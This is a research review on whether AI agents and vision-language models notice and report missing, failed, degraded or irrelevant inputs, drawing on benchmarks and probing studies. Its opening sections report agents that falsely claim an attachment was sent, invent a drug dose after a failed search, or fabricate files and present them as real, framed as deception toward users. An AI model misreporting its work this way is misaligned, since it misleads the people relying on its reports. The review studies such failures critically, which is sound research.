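An agent that does not mention a failure may not have noticed it. Its written reasoning sometimes shows whether it did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a handbook. The agent noted that it could not read the file and would not be able to attach it. Two steps later, it sent an email saying the handbook was attached. The agent had noticed the problem but may have lost track of it rather than chosen to hide it.

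In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on tasks with broken tools and unsuitable files. When the file reader returned an error, the models answered without disclosing the failure or their real source in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they created a fake file and passed it off as real in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did so in that task, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's work against deception.

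The researchers call this behaviour deception and define it formally. Let *g* be the task, *τ* the full record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. The function Φ equals 1 if the task appears complete and 0 if it does not. Deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

meaning that the report shows success where the record shows failure. The definition requires neither an intention to deceive nor awareness of the failure, so the rates combine unnoticed failures with concealed ones. In one log, the agent's search for the dose of a drug returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose. Here the agent very likely knew that it had no source. But this is one of ten cases that the researchers selected, and they do not estimate how common such cases are.

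In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) provide better evidence that agents can notice a problem and still answer. They asked agents how many catalogue records met several conditions, but the catalogue returned wrong counts, for instance by ignoring a condition. When agents were warned that the count had failed a consistency check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on intact tasks to 0.43, but they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of these runs.

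The agents mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers, so they were not always concealing it. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, although one model still gave them 59% of the time. Many agents seem to have assumed they had to give a number.

*DecepEval* (2026) includes a design for separating these explanations. The agent receives an error indicating that a document does not exist, while the recipient sees only the agent's final report. Researchers could also ask the agent afterwards whether the download had worked, as they could ask a model whether it had received an X-ray.

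### Does an explicit error message help?

The table compares how often agents failed to deal openly with a fault. The measures differ, so the useful comparison is across each row.

| Study | What it counts | Explicit error | Empty result | Content that could pass as usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest replies | 0% | 8.1% | 18.6% (outdated) |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong or unsupported answers | 16.0% | 19.8% | 35.2% (partial) |
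| Kraishan | Faults not treated as a problem | 8.7% | not tested | 41.2% (wrong value) |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers that did not disclose the problem | 62.5% | not tested | 76.4% (unsuitable file) |

Models dealt best with explicit errors in every study. Kraishan also found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault, partly because the test software produced errors of its own. The agents' 58.8% detection rate for wrong values therefore overstates how well they noticed them. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had ten recent models continue the same online-shopping tasks after a correct value, a wrong value or an error. Wrong values roughly halved the models' success, and every model handled them worse than errors. Wrong values differ from missing inputs, but in both cases the agent may see no sign of failure.

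The studies disagree more about how well agents handle explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single fact that could not be guessed and let the model reply in ordinary sentences. Guo and colleagues required a fixed format for many tasks, such as multiple choice, which left little room to report an error. When they removed that requirement for three models, the share of undisclosed problems fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. The format therefore explains part of the difference, and the choice of models and the longer tasks may explain some of the rest.

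Missing text and silence usually come without an error message, because a question stripped of its premise is still grammatical and a silent recording is still a valid audio file. The closest equivalent to an error message is the "missing line" marker in *AbsenceBench*, which also helped. Software could add such a signal when an upload fails or a recording contains no sound, but a search engine does not detect that the answer is missing from its collection. Ordinary tools also often fail without a signal. Dip and colleagues found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research databases and similar services. Some ignored a misnamed search filter and returned a count up to 691 times too large, with a status code that indicated success.

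## Do models notice when an input is degraded or irrelevant?

Like a silent tool failure, a blurred photograph or a picture of the wrong thing reaches a model as a valid file with no error message. Models often answer anyway. As image quality falls, their confidence usually falls much less than their accuracy, and many accept questions about objects that are not in the picture. But models that read images equally well can differ greatly in whether they report that part of an image is unreadable.

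### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 50% as photographs get darker, its average confidence should also drop by about 40 points, so that users can tell its answers have become less reliable.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested whether two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, notice when a photograph is degraded. The models had to pick the right dish from four options for each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate the faults of phone pictures, such as compression, motion blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths. The experiment recorded stated confidence, which is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, and internal confidence, which is the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

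Qwen2-VL identified 99% of the clean photographs and at least 87% in every other condition except the darkest, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise. In that condition its accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points, to 87%, and its internal confidence by 5.7 points. SmolVLM, which rarely stated its confidence, fell from 97% to 42% accuracy in the same condition.

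Ferdous also checked whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each condition. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2-VL's internal confidence scored above 0.9 in most conditions, while its stated confidence was often near 0.5. Ferdous concludes that small models have more information about their own errors than they can express in words.

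That conclusion rests on very few errors. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, so its score of 0.92 there reflects the rank of a single wrong answer. The 0.91 under severe glare is better evidence because it comes from 13 errors. In the darkest condition, with 78 errors, the score was only 0.62, which is statistically compatible with chance. Internal confidence may pick out occasional mistakes on readable photographs, but in this test it did not reveal that a photograph was too dark to read.

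Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, ran a much larger test, with 40 models and 18 kinds of damage to medical images. Three radiologists set two levels for each kind. The milder level leaves the diagnostic features intact, and the more severe one makes diagnosis difficult but still possible. Confidence here means consistency. The researchers put each question to a model ten times and calculated

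*C* = 1 − *H* / log *K*, with *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *K* is the number of options and *pᵢ* the share of runs that chose option *i*. Ten identical answers give *C* = 1. With four options, a split of eight answers to two gives *C* = 0.64. Overconfidence is the average of *C* minus the accuracy, and it grew as the images got worse. Liu and colleagues call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

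The name overstates the result. A model that picks option A every time out of habit gets a perfect *C* of 1, so *C* is not a probability of being right. The size of the gap at any one level means little, although its growth is informative. The loss of accuracy was also modest, averaging 3.0 points relative to clean images across all models and both levels of damage. And because the radiologists discarded images that had lost their diagnostic features, answering was the right response to every remaining image. The benchmark shows that models lose more accuracy than consistency, which is a different failure from overlooking an input gap.

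Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, even on ordinary scans. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six models on 4,032 slices of brain MRI and 70 control images that showed noise or something other than a brain. The models answered nearly every question. Their average stated confidence when wrong ranged from 82% to 97%, and the most accurate model was also the most confident in its errors. If these models rarely state low confidence, a clinic could hardly use it to identify bad scans.

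Refusals may be a better sign than confidence that a model has noticed a degraded input. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) recorded refusals separately from accuracy and confidence while increasing the noise, blur and compression of images in five steps. It tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now obsolete, but few other experiments record refusals, accuracy and confidence separately. Confidence stayed high as accuracy fell. When asked where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken, Claude answered Lake Como once the picture was blurred enough, and its stated confidence never fell below 60%.

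Yet the same models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. They recognised heavy blur more often than heavy noise, which they occasionally mistook for a pointillist painting. GPT-4 Vision refused more blurred pictures than the other models and also had the most accurate confidence figures. Part of that accuracy came from leaving refusals out of the calculation, so that the model was scored on easier pictures. But users also benefit from the refusals, because they get fewer answers about pictures the model can't read. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer can still be useful if it declines the pictures it would probably get wrong.

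### Photographs taken by blind people

Tests with artificial damage usually apply one fault at a time, but a real photograph can be blurred, tilted and badly framed at once. The best-known collection of naturally flawed images is VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. According to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), crowd workers found about 28% of the questions difficult to answer. *HalluPrism* (2026) uses 4,319 VizWiz examples and tells models to return "unanswerable" if the image is too unclear.

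In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) asked four models to identify the household products in 1,859 VizWiz photographs. The best model was correct on 98% of the photographs without quality problems. GPT-4.1 did best on flawed photographs, with 75% correct, but its accuracy was only 69% on those with several flaws.

A flawed photograph can still contain enough information to identify what it shows. Garg and colleagues give six examples, including a blurred can of chicken corn chowder, in which sighted people can recognise the product but none of the four models fully could. Ideally, a model would read these labels, but one that can't should say so and ask for another picture, perhaps with the can turned round.

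Blind users need that warning more than most people do. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after repeated attempts, and an analysis in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. Asking a sighted person is not always an acceptable alternative. In Garg and colleagues' own survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, more than half preferred to use only AI when privacy mattered most.

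### A single unreadable label

Sometimes only the part of an image that the user asks about is unreadable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) created such cases from 250 charts in scientific papers by blurring one element of a chart and asking a model about it. In some charts, nothing else in the figure hinted at the blurred element, so the correct response was to admit that it was unreadable. In others, the model could work out the answer, for example by reading a bar's value off the axis. Including both kinds prevents a model from doing well by refusing every question about a blurred element.

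When the blurred element was unrecoverable, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases. In one chart the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and the model answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases.

The two models were otherwise about equally good at reading charts. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for its descriptions and answered 78.4% of the reasoning questions correctly, while Gemini scored 90.2 and answered 81.0% correctly. A general weakness with charts therefore does not explain GPT-5.2's inventions. More likely, its training left it with a stronger tendency to supply an answer, although the experiment does not test this.

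### Are partial gaps easier to notice than total ones?

If models resemble the patients in Michel and colleagues' account, they should notice partial gaps in their input more often than total ones. No published study appears to test this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to fit the prediction. It admitted uncertainty about most of the unrecoverable labels in Oamen and colleagues' test, but almost never withheld an answer when Han and colleagues removed whole images. However, the first test accepted open-ended replies, which made it easier to report a problem than the second test's fixed format did. OpenAI's models don't show this pattern. GPT-5.2 made up nearly all the blurred labels, and its successor, GPT-5.5, withheld an answer for 13.1% of the missing images.

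*MathDoc* (2026) provides evidence against the prediction. It uses noisy scans of mathematics exams in which some questions are unrecognisable. When Qwen3-VL-8B received a full page, it refused only 1.82% of those questions. Refusals became more common when the researchers cropped the image to the unrecognisable question. Cropping made the gap fill most of the image instead of a small part of it, so here the more complete gap was easier to notice. But cropping also removed everything else the model had to transcribe, and this narrower task may have helped as much as the gap's larger share of the image.

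The closest experiment is in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026). They degraded X-rays and other radiology images, photographs of retinas and pictures of skin lesions with noise or blur in 15 steps, from the clean image to a completely black one. At every step they asked the same multiple-choice question, with and without an option to abstain. They followed only the cases in which a model had answered correctly and with little uncertainty on the clean image.

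Their reference point, the breaking point, is the first step at which the model does no better across all cases than it would by always giving the same answer. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of the cases and "no" for the other half, this is the first step at which the model still answers no more than 50% of the cases both confidently and correctly.

Only one of the three models, MedGemma, was usable. Ovis abstained on every clean retinal photograph and on 98.6% of the clean radiology images, so its abstentions don't indicate image quality. LLaVA-Med was almost never confident. MedGemma abstained on fewer than 3% of the clean images in each dataset. At its breaking point, it still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the damage was noise or blur. After that point, it abstained consistently in some cases but switched between answering and abstaining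 in others as the image got worse.

The experiment is also inconclusive because noise and blur weaken the whole image, whereas the clinical prediction concerns people who lose only part of their vision. In addition, a model should answer from a slightly blurred X-ray, which is still readable, but not from a black square. If abstentions rise with severity, that may just show good judgement.

A direct test would keep the question unanswerable while varying the size of the gap. Researchers could ask for the name of a category in a chart under four conditions:

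- Only that label is blurred.
- Every label is blurred.
- A blank image replaces the chart.
- No image arrives.

They would also ask about the intact chart, to count false alarms. If the prediction holds for models, flags should be most common in the first condition. Oamen and colleagues have already built that condition and the intact control, so the experiment would mainly need the other three conditions.

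### Why irrelevance requires a different judgement

An irrelevant input arrives in perfect condition. In an example from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, a user shows a model a picture of a dog surfing and asks, "What color is the ball?" There is no ball. To respond well, the model has to do several things:

1. It works out what the question takes for granted, which is that the picture contains a ball.
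2. It searches the picture and finds a dog, a surfboard and the sea.
3. It decides what the failed search means. The ball could be hidden behind the dog or too small to see, but a clear picture with no trace of one makes it more likely that there is none.
4. It tells the user that the picture does not contain a ball.

If the model skips the search, it can still give a fluent answer such as "The ball is green", because balls have colours and the question is about colour.

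The same picture would be perfectly suitable for "What is the dog standing on?", so irrelevance belongs to the combination of picture and question.

Zhang and colleagues define this kind of conflict as

Obj(*T*) ⊄ Obj(*V*),

which means that the text *T* involves at least one object that is not among the objects in the image *V*. In the example, Obj(*T*) contains the ball and Obj(*V*) does not. Taken literally, the definition is too broad. "Is there a ball in the picture?" also mentions a ball, but it does not assume that one exists, and "No" is a complete answer. A model therefore has to compare the picture with what the question presupposes, not with every noun in it.

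When a picture is unrelated to the question, nearly all of the question's assumptions are false. A false premise may concern only a single detail of an otherwise suitable picture. An irrelevant sentence in a solvable problem doesn't make any of the problem's assumptions false, and the model should ignore it.

### Unrelated images

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to classify mammograms by breast density and by BI-RADS category, a standard scale that guides decisions such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. They then replaced each mammogram with an ordinary photograph or a blank grey image, or removed it. "None of the above" was always an option, and it was the correct choice whenever the mammogram had been replaced or removed. The table shows how often each model chose it. The columns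 for the absent mammogram average the three conditions.

| Model | BI-RADS, real mammogram | BI-RADS, mammogram absent | Density, real mammogram | Density, mammogram absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% | 0% | 20.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |

Qwen2-VL rejected invalid images about as well as InternVL3, but in the BI-RADS task it also rejected most of the real mammograms. MedGemma assigned a BI-RADS category to every image, including holiday-style photographs and blank squares, with a confidence of about 95 out of 100.

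Lingshu chose "none of the above" for the unrelated photograph but not for the blank or missing image, so its average of 20.6% over the three conditions implies a rate of about 62% for the photograph. This difference would be expected if noticing a problem requires some input that can clash with the question, which is also the idea behind the partial-gap prediction. The other three models do not clearly show the same contrast, so it may be specific to Lingshu's training.

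These models could barely use the mammograms even when they had them. None beat the 59.4% accuracy of always choosing the most common BI-RADS category. When the researchers shuffled the answer options and added a few fillers, 77% of MedGemma's BI-RADS answers changed. "None of the above" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the picture is not a mammogram or that the mammogram fits no category. The results are therefore weak evidence about more capable models.

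*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that models trained to reject wrong images still made errors with look-alikes, mainly in sets of X-rays. When a hospital attaches the wrong image, it is much more likely to be another X-ray than an unrelated photograph.

### False premises about an image

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test of questions like the one about the ball. They had a language model rewrite questions about real photographs so that each conflicted with its picture, and human annotators checked the rewritten questions. Some mentioned an object that was not there, and others gave an object the wrong attribute, such as calling a green apple red, or the wrong position. On 2,000 test questions, GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 57% or 59% of its answers, depending on which model judged them. LLaVA-v1.5-7B did so in 84% or 93%. Models did best on questions about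 absent objects and worst on those with false relationships, such as a cat "on the table" that is on the floor.

A model might accept a false premise because it cannot detect the problem or because it does not check for one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with 654 flawed requests. Some referred to an object missing from the scene, and some were ambiguous, such as an instruction to turn off "the computer" in a room with several. Others relied on contradictory information or asked for something impossible. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 35%. When the researchers asked directly about the possible flaw, for example whether the object was present, o3 was right 83% of the time and GPT-4o 65%.

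Yan and colleagues infer that the models have the necessary skills but often fail to use them unprompted. The gap is large, especially for absent objects, where o3 went from 28% unprompted to 96% when asked directly. But every request in the set was flawed, so the correct reply to the direct question appears to have been the same for all requests of one type. The published totals fit this, since the answers split into groups of 354 and 300, and the counts for the four types add up to the same two numbers.

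A model that tends to answer "no" would score well on absent objects even if it couldn't tell that they were absent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have this bias, since it scored 96% on absent objects, where "no" was correct, and 3% on contradictions, where "yes" was correct. The bias is a less likely explanation for the results of o3, which scored at least 75% on all four types. Asking the same direct questions about scenes without a flaw would show how much of a model's score comes from detecting flaws.

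The same experiment also supports the claim that models notice more than they report. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before its answer and scored the two separately. The reasoning identified the flaw in 41% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 18%. For the smaller open models, the two scores were almost the same, which suggests that they usually missed the flaw altogether.

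Newer models can do much better. Oamen and colleagues gave eight models charts and asked about things the charts did not contain, such as a benchmark line, and about values that were 20–30% off. They also asked questions the charts could not answer and supplied captions with false claims. Models earned the most credit for rejecting the false material or saying that the information was not there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 0.91 out of 1. This score is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's results because the test used charts instead of everyday photographs, but it shows that a current model can reject most false premises without a special warning.

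### Distracting text

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, adding an irrelevant sentence to a math problem often led language models to the wrong answer. For example, a problem might read, "A nurse has 12 bandages and uses 5. Three of the bandages are blue. How many are left?" The answer is 7, but a model that uses every number might also subtract the three blue ones. Those models are long out of date, and there appears to be no comparable published test of the leading models of 2026.

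The closest recent evidence concerns false text rather than irrelevant text. Oamen and colleagues inserted two or three false claims into otherwise accurate captions and asked models to describe the charts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly followed the image. Phi-4 Multimodal, a much weaker model, followed the image for only about 5% of the false claims. Its descriptions still scored slightly higher with the partly false caption (61.7) than with no caption (59.5), presumably because the accurate parts of the caption helped more than the false claims hurt.

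Models that resist false captions may still be distracted by the irrelevant detail in the bandage problem. A model can catch a false caption by comparing it with the chart, but the sentence about blue bandages is true, so the model has to recognise that colour does not affect the number left. A good test would give current models the same problems with and without the extra sentence, and count needless refusals as well as wrong answers, since a model that refuses to answer because of the extra sentence has also been distracted by it.

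## Does the gap register inside a model that answers anyway?

A false description of a picture does not show whether the model missed the gap or detected it and answered anyway. Hong and Quan tried to tell which had happened by examining the probabilities and activations behind the answer. They asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions about positions, numbers of objects, general knowledge and whether an object was present. They then used three measurements to sort the resulting 9,000 cases, comparing each model's behaviour with the real picture and with a black one.

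### Three measurements on a black picture

Latent Anomaly Detection measures whether a black picture makes the model more likely to write a sentence such as "The image is completely black." Let *S*(*a* | image, *q*) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the sentence *a*, given the image and the question *q*. Then

gain = maxₐ [*S*(*a* | black, *q*) − *S*(*a* | real, *q*)],

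where *a* is one of six fixed sentences. Hong and Quan count the black picture as registered if the gain is above 1.5, which means that each token of the sentence has become about *e*^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely.

The Visual Necessity Score measures how far the answer depends on the picture. At each step of an answer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token *w*. If *P*(*w*) is that probability with the real picture and *P′*(*w*) with the black one, the divergence between them is

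*D* = Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*) / *P′*(*w*)].

*D* is zero if the picture makes no difference. Many words in an answer would be the same with any picture, so the researchers average *D* over the 30% of steps where it is largest. They count the picture as mattering if this average is above 1.0.

Finally, a second language model reads the response to the black picture and judges whether it answers or refuses. Saying that the picture is black counts as refusing. In a manual check of 200 cases, the judge was right about 95% of the time.

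In one published example, Llama-3.2-11B was asked what is forbidden near a round blue road sign marked with a red cross. It replied that it was a no-entry sign when given the photograph, and that it was the European sign for "No Entry" when given the black picture.

1. The gain was 2.52, so each token of the best-fitting sentence about the black picture had become about 12 times as likely. The black picture registered.
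2. The divergence was 1.64, so the picture mattered to the answer.
3. The model gave an answer and did not mention that the picture was black.

Hong and Quan call this outcome Visual Sycophancy, although no user pressured the model. The example also shows a weakness in the second step, since both replies amount to "no entry" and the divergence must come largely from wording. The question also describes the sign well enough for a model to guess without seeing it.

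In another example, the researchers asked Pixtral-12B, "Why would you use this bag?" It answered that the bag was for travel when shown the photograph of an open suitcase, and "To hold your lunch" when shown the black picture. The gain was only 0.02, so the procedure stopped at the first step and labelled the case Perceptual Blindness, even though the black picture had clearly changed the answer. The same is true of most cases with this label, since 284 of about 500 were above the threshold for divergence. In these cases the black picture affected the model without making it much more likely to call the picture black. The 5.6% estimate for cases in which the gap did not register is therefore probably too high.

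### Differences between models

The table gives the share of cases with each outcome for seven of the nine models and for a larger Llama model that Hong and Quan tested separately. The last row covers all nine models.

| Model | Gain too small (Perceptual Blindness) | Registers, but the answer hardly depends on the picture (Language Shortcut) | Registers and matters, but the model invents an answer (Visual Sycophancy) | Registers and matters, and the model refuses (Robust Refusal) |
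|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.4% | 34.7% | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
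| All nine models | 5.6% | 18.6% | 28.1% | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often, but their results support this only for Llama. The share of Visual Sycophancy rises with size in both the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. When inventions with any label are counted, however, the rate on black pictures rises with size from 45.8% to 76.4% in Llama and falls slightly from 45.8% to 40.4% in Qwen2.5. With random noise instead of black pictures, Visual Sycophancy fell from 46.2% in the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 6.9% in the larger one. The effect of size also can't be separated from that of precision, because both large models ran with 4-bit weights and the small ones with 16-bit weights.

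The difference between generations is much more convincing. The two Qwen3-VL models refused 93–98% of the time with black pictures and 94–95% with noise. They also had the highest accuracy on the real pictures, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Hong and Quan suspect the cause is a change Qwen made to the later stages of training, but they cannot separate this from other changes between the generations. Their two attempts to retrain Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed, although the measurements were somewhat useful for deciding when a model should abstain.

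### A correction that reversed the main result

Earlier versions of the study reported that 75.9% of cases were Visual Sycophancy and that the models practically never refused. The error was in the last step, where Hong and Quan compared the response's probability per token with that of the most probable fixed sentence about a missing or black picture, instead of reading the response. If the response was more probable, they assumed the model had invented an answer.

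A model builds its response from its most probable tokens, so the response nearly always wins this comparison, even when it says the picture is black. It won in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached the last step, and 4,299 of those responses were refusals. The old method labelled 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's cases as Visual Sycophancy, although the model invented an answer for only 1.1% of the black pictures.

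The researchers recalculated the results from the stored responses. In the earlier versions, more accurate models seemed to have more Visual Sycophancy, but in the corrected version they have less (the rank correlation went from +0.60 to −0.65).

The new labels better match what people see in the responses. Two annotators read 150 cases without knowing the measurements. The gain separated responses that acknowledged a problem with the picture from the rest with an AUROC of 0.885 (0.5 is chance). The divergence separated changed or missing answers from unchanged ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.749.

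### What the probes detect

The linear probes provide separate evidence that a black picture registers. Hong and Quan trained one for every layer, using the activations at the last text token before the answer. In eight of the nine models, the probes told black pictures from real ones with at least 99.6% accuracy from the first layer onwards. In Llama-3.2-11B, accuracy started no better than chance and reached 100% by the fourth layer, which fits the different way this model takes in images. When the researchers labelled the real pictures at random, the probes never got above 53%, so the method does not find a difference between just any two sets of pictures.

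The probe and the gain both show that the model detects blackness, but not that it treats the black picture as a missing input. Black pictures are an easy test for a probe. The gain is similarly weak evidence, because "The image is completely black" becomes more probable when the picture is black, just as "The image shows a dog" would with a photograph of a dog.

Hong and Quan's test of the fixed sentences may bear on this difference, but the results are hard to interpret. When they used only "I cannot determine the answer from this image", the gain was too small in 96.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's cases. This might mean that the model detects a black picture without concluding that it cannot answer. But the gain was also too small in 81.3% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, which nearly always refuses, so the sentence may be a poor test.

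A better test would include questions that a black picture can answer, such as "What colour is this picture?" A signal that an input is missing should appear when the question is about a fracture but not when it is about the picture's colour, whereas a signal that only responds to darkness would appear both times.

The probe results also don't explain why the models behave so differently. The probes were almost perfect for all nine models, yet the models invented answers at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. Almost all of that variation must come from what happens to the information after it registers.

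### Does the model use the signal?

If a model refuses only when the picture is black, some information about the blackness must reach the answer, because nothing else in the request has changed. It is much less clear what happens in a model like Pixtral, which usually invents an answer. A large divergence between its answer probabilities with and without the photograph would not show that it detects the loss. Removing the photograph also removes its details, which would change the probabilities even in a model that could not detect the loss.

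To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. They can do this by patching, which copies activations from one run into another, or by steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run.

Hong and Quan do not claim that the models use the signal their probes detect, and they cite patching results from Zhang's *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) as a reason for caution. Zhang studied wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Zhang applied each model's output stage to its middle layers and found that, in 68–91% of the errors depending on the model, the correct answer was the most probable token in at least one of those layers. But patching whole layers, one token position at a time, corrected none of the errors in two of the three models and at most one in 50 in the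 third.

Neither half of this result is strong evidence that the middle layers represent the correct answer. They favoured "yes" in 95–100% of the errors where "yes" was correct, but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of those where "no" was correct. Layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same pattern.

The patching test was also unlikely to correct anything. When the right answer was "yes" and the model said "no", for example, Zhang copied in activations from a different question that the model had correctly answered "no". There is little reason to expect those activations to change the answer to "yes", whether or not the model uses the signal in its middle layers.

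Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, ran a more informative test with pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Models sometimes say the banana is yellow. Probes could identify the colour in the picture almost equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. The researchers then copied activations at a single layer from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Copying the activations for only the last token changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0–1% of cases. Copying them for every token changed it in 60–84%, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens.

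Later layers therefore use information stored at the image tokens, and a test that patches only the last token can miss this. The finding also matters for Hong and Quan's probes, which read a text token just before the answer. The signal they detect might be a copy with little influence, while the model relies on information held elsewhere. However, replacing every image token at one layer is close to replacing the picture itself, so the experiment shows that models use what they encode about a picture, but not which part of it they use.

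The errors in which a model fails to use what it has encoded seem to be common. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's. Because a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a minimum. Let *a* be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and *b* the share after the researchers make the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. If the probe would find nothing in at least a share *b* of the cases where the evidence is truly absent, then the share of errors with evidence is at least

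1 − *a* / *b*.

This gives minimums of 77.5% and 61.0%. The researchers then increased the model's attention to the part of the picture that contained the object. The change corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which suggests that the probe detects something the model can use.

Steering also shows that some signals found by probes can affect what a model writes. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), adding or subtracting a probe's weights changed the models' descriptions of a picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered three models towards the colour in the picture, but even at the layer that worked best, this raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, or about eleven more correct answers out of 293.

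### Neurons that respond to absent objects

A question that doesn't match the picture is closer to an input gap than a wrongly coloured banana is. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked for neurons in LLaVA-v1.5 that respond differently to a word depending on whether the picture shows what the word describes. If a picture shows a dog on a bed, for example, "meadow" should activate these neurons but "bed" should not.

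The researchers changed 900 such neurons in the middle layers, about 0.25% of the total. Normally the model correctly said "no" to 48.0% of questions about something the picture did not show. Setting the neurons to zero lowered this to 41.5%, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

This is the closest evidence for a comparator, because the neurons respond to the relation between a word and the picture, and the model uses them to some extent. But the effect was small, particularly when the researchers doubled the neurons' activity. They also selected the neurons on the same questions they used to test them, which could make the effect look larger than it would be on new questions.

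*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a further hint. When researchers injected a concept into a model given a white picture, the concept became much more probable but the model did not mention it. Injection worked much better with natural scenes. The paper attributes the difference to an internal check against the picture. A simpler possibility is that an ordinary description of a white picture was still more probable than the injected concept.

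None of these experiments changed the signal that Hong and Quan's probes detect. A future experiment could remove the difference between black and real pictures from Qwen3-VL's activations and test whether the model starts to invent answers, or strengthen that difference in Pixtral and test whether it starts to refuse. If neither change had any effect, the probes would probably be detecting something that the models do not use to decide whether to answer.

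### Unanswerable questions about a text

The earliest such work on text, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), trained a classifier on a model's last layer to recognise questions that the accompanying passage could not answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, also tested whether such a signal influences the answer.

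In one of their examples, the passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. The passage is on topic but lacks the answer. The researchers took the average activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

*v* = mean(*h* | unanswerable) − mean(*h* | answerable).

They calculated this direction at many layers and positions and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when they added it to the activations. They then scored each new question by how far its activations point along *v*. On new sets of questions, the score's recall fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier.

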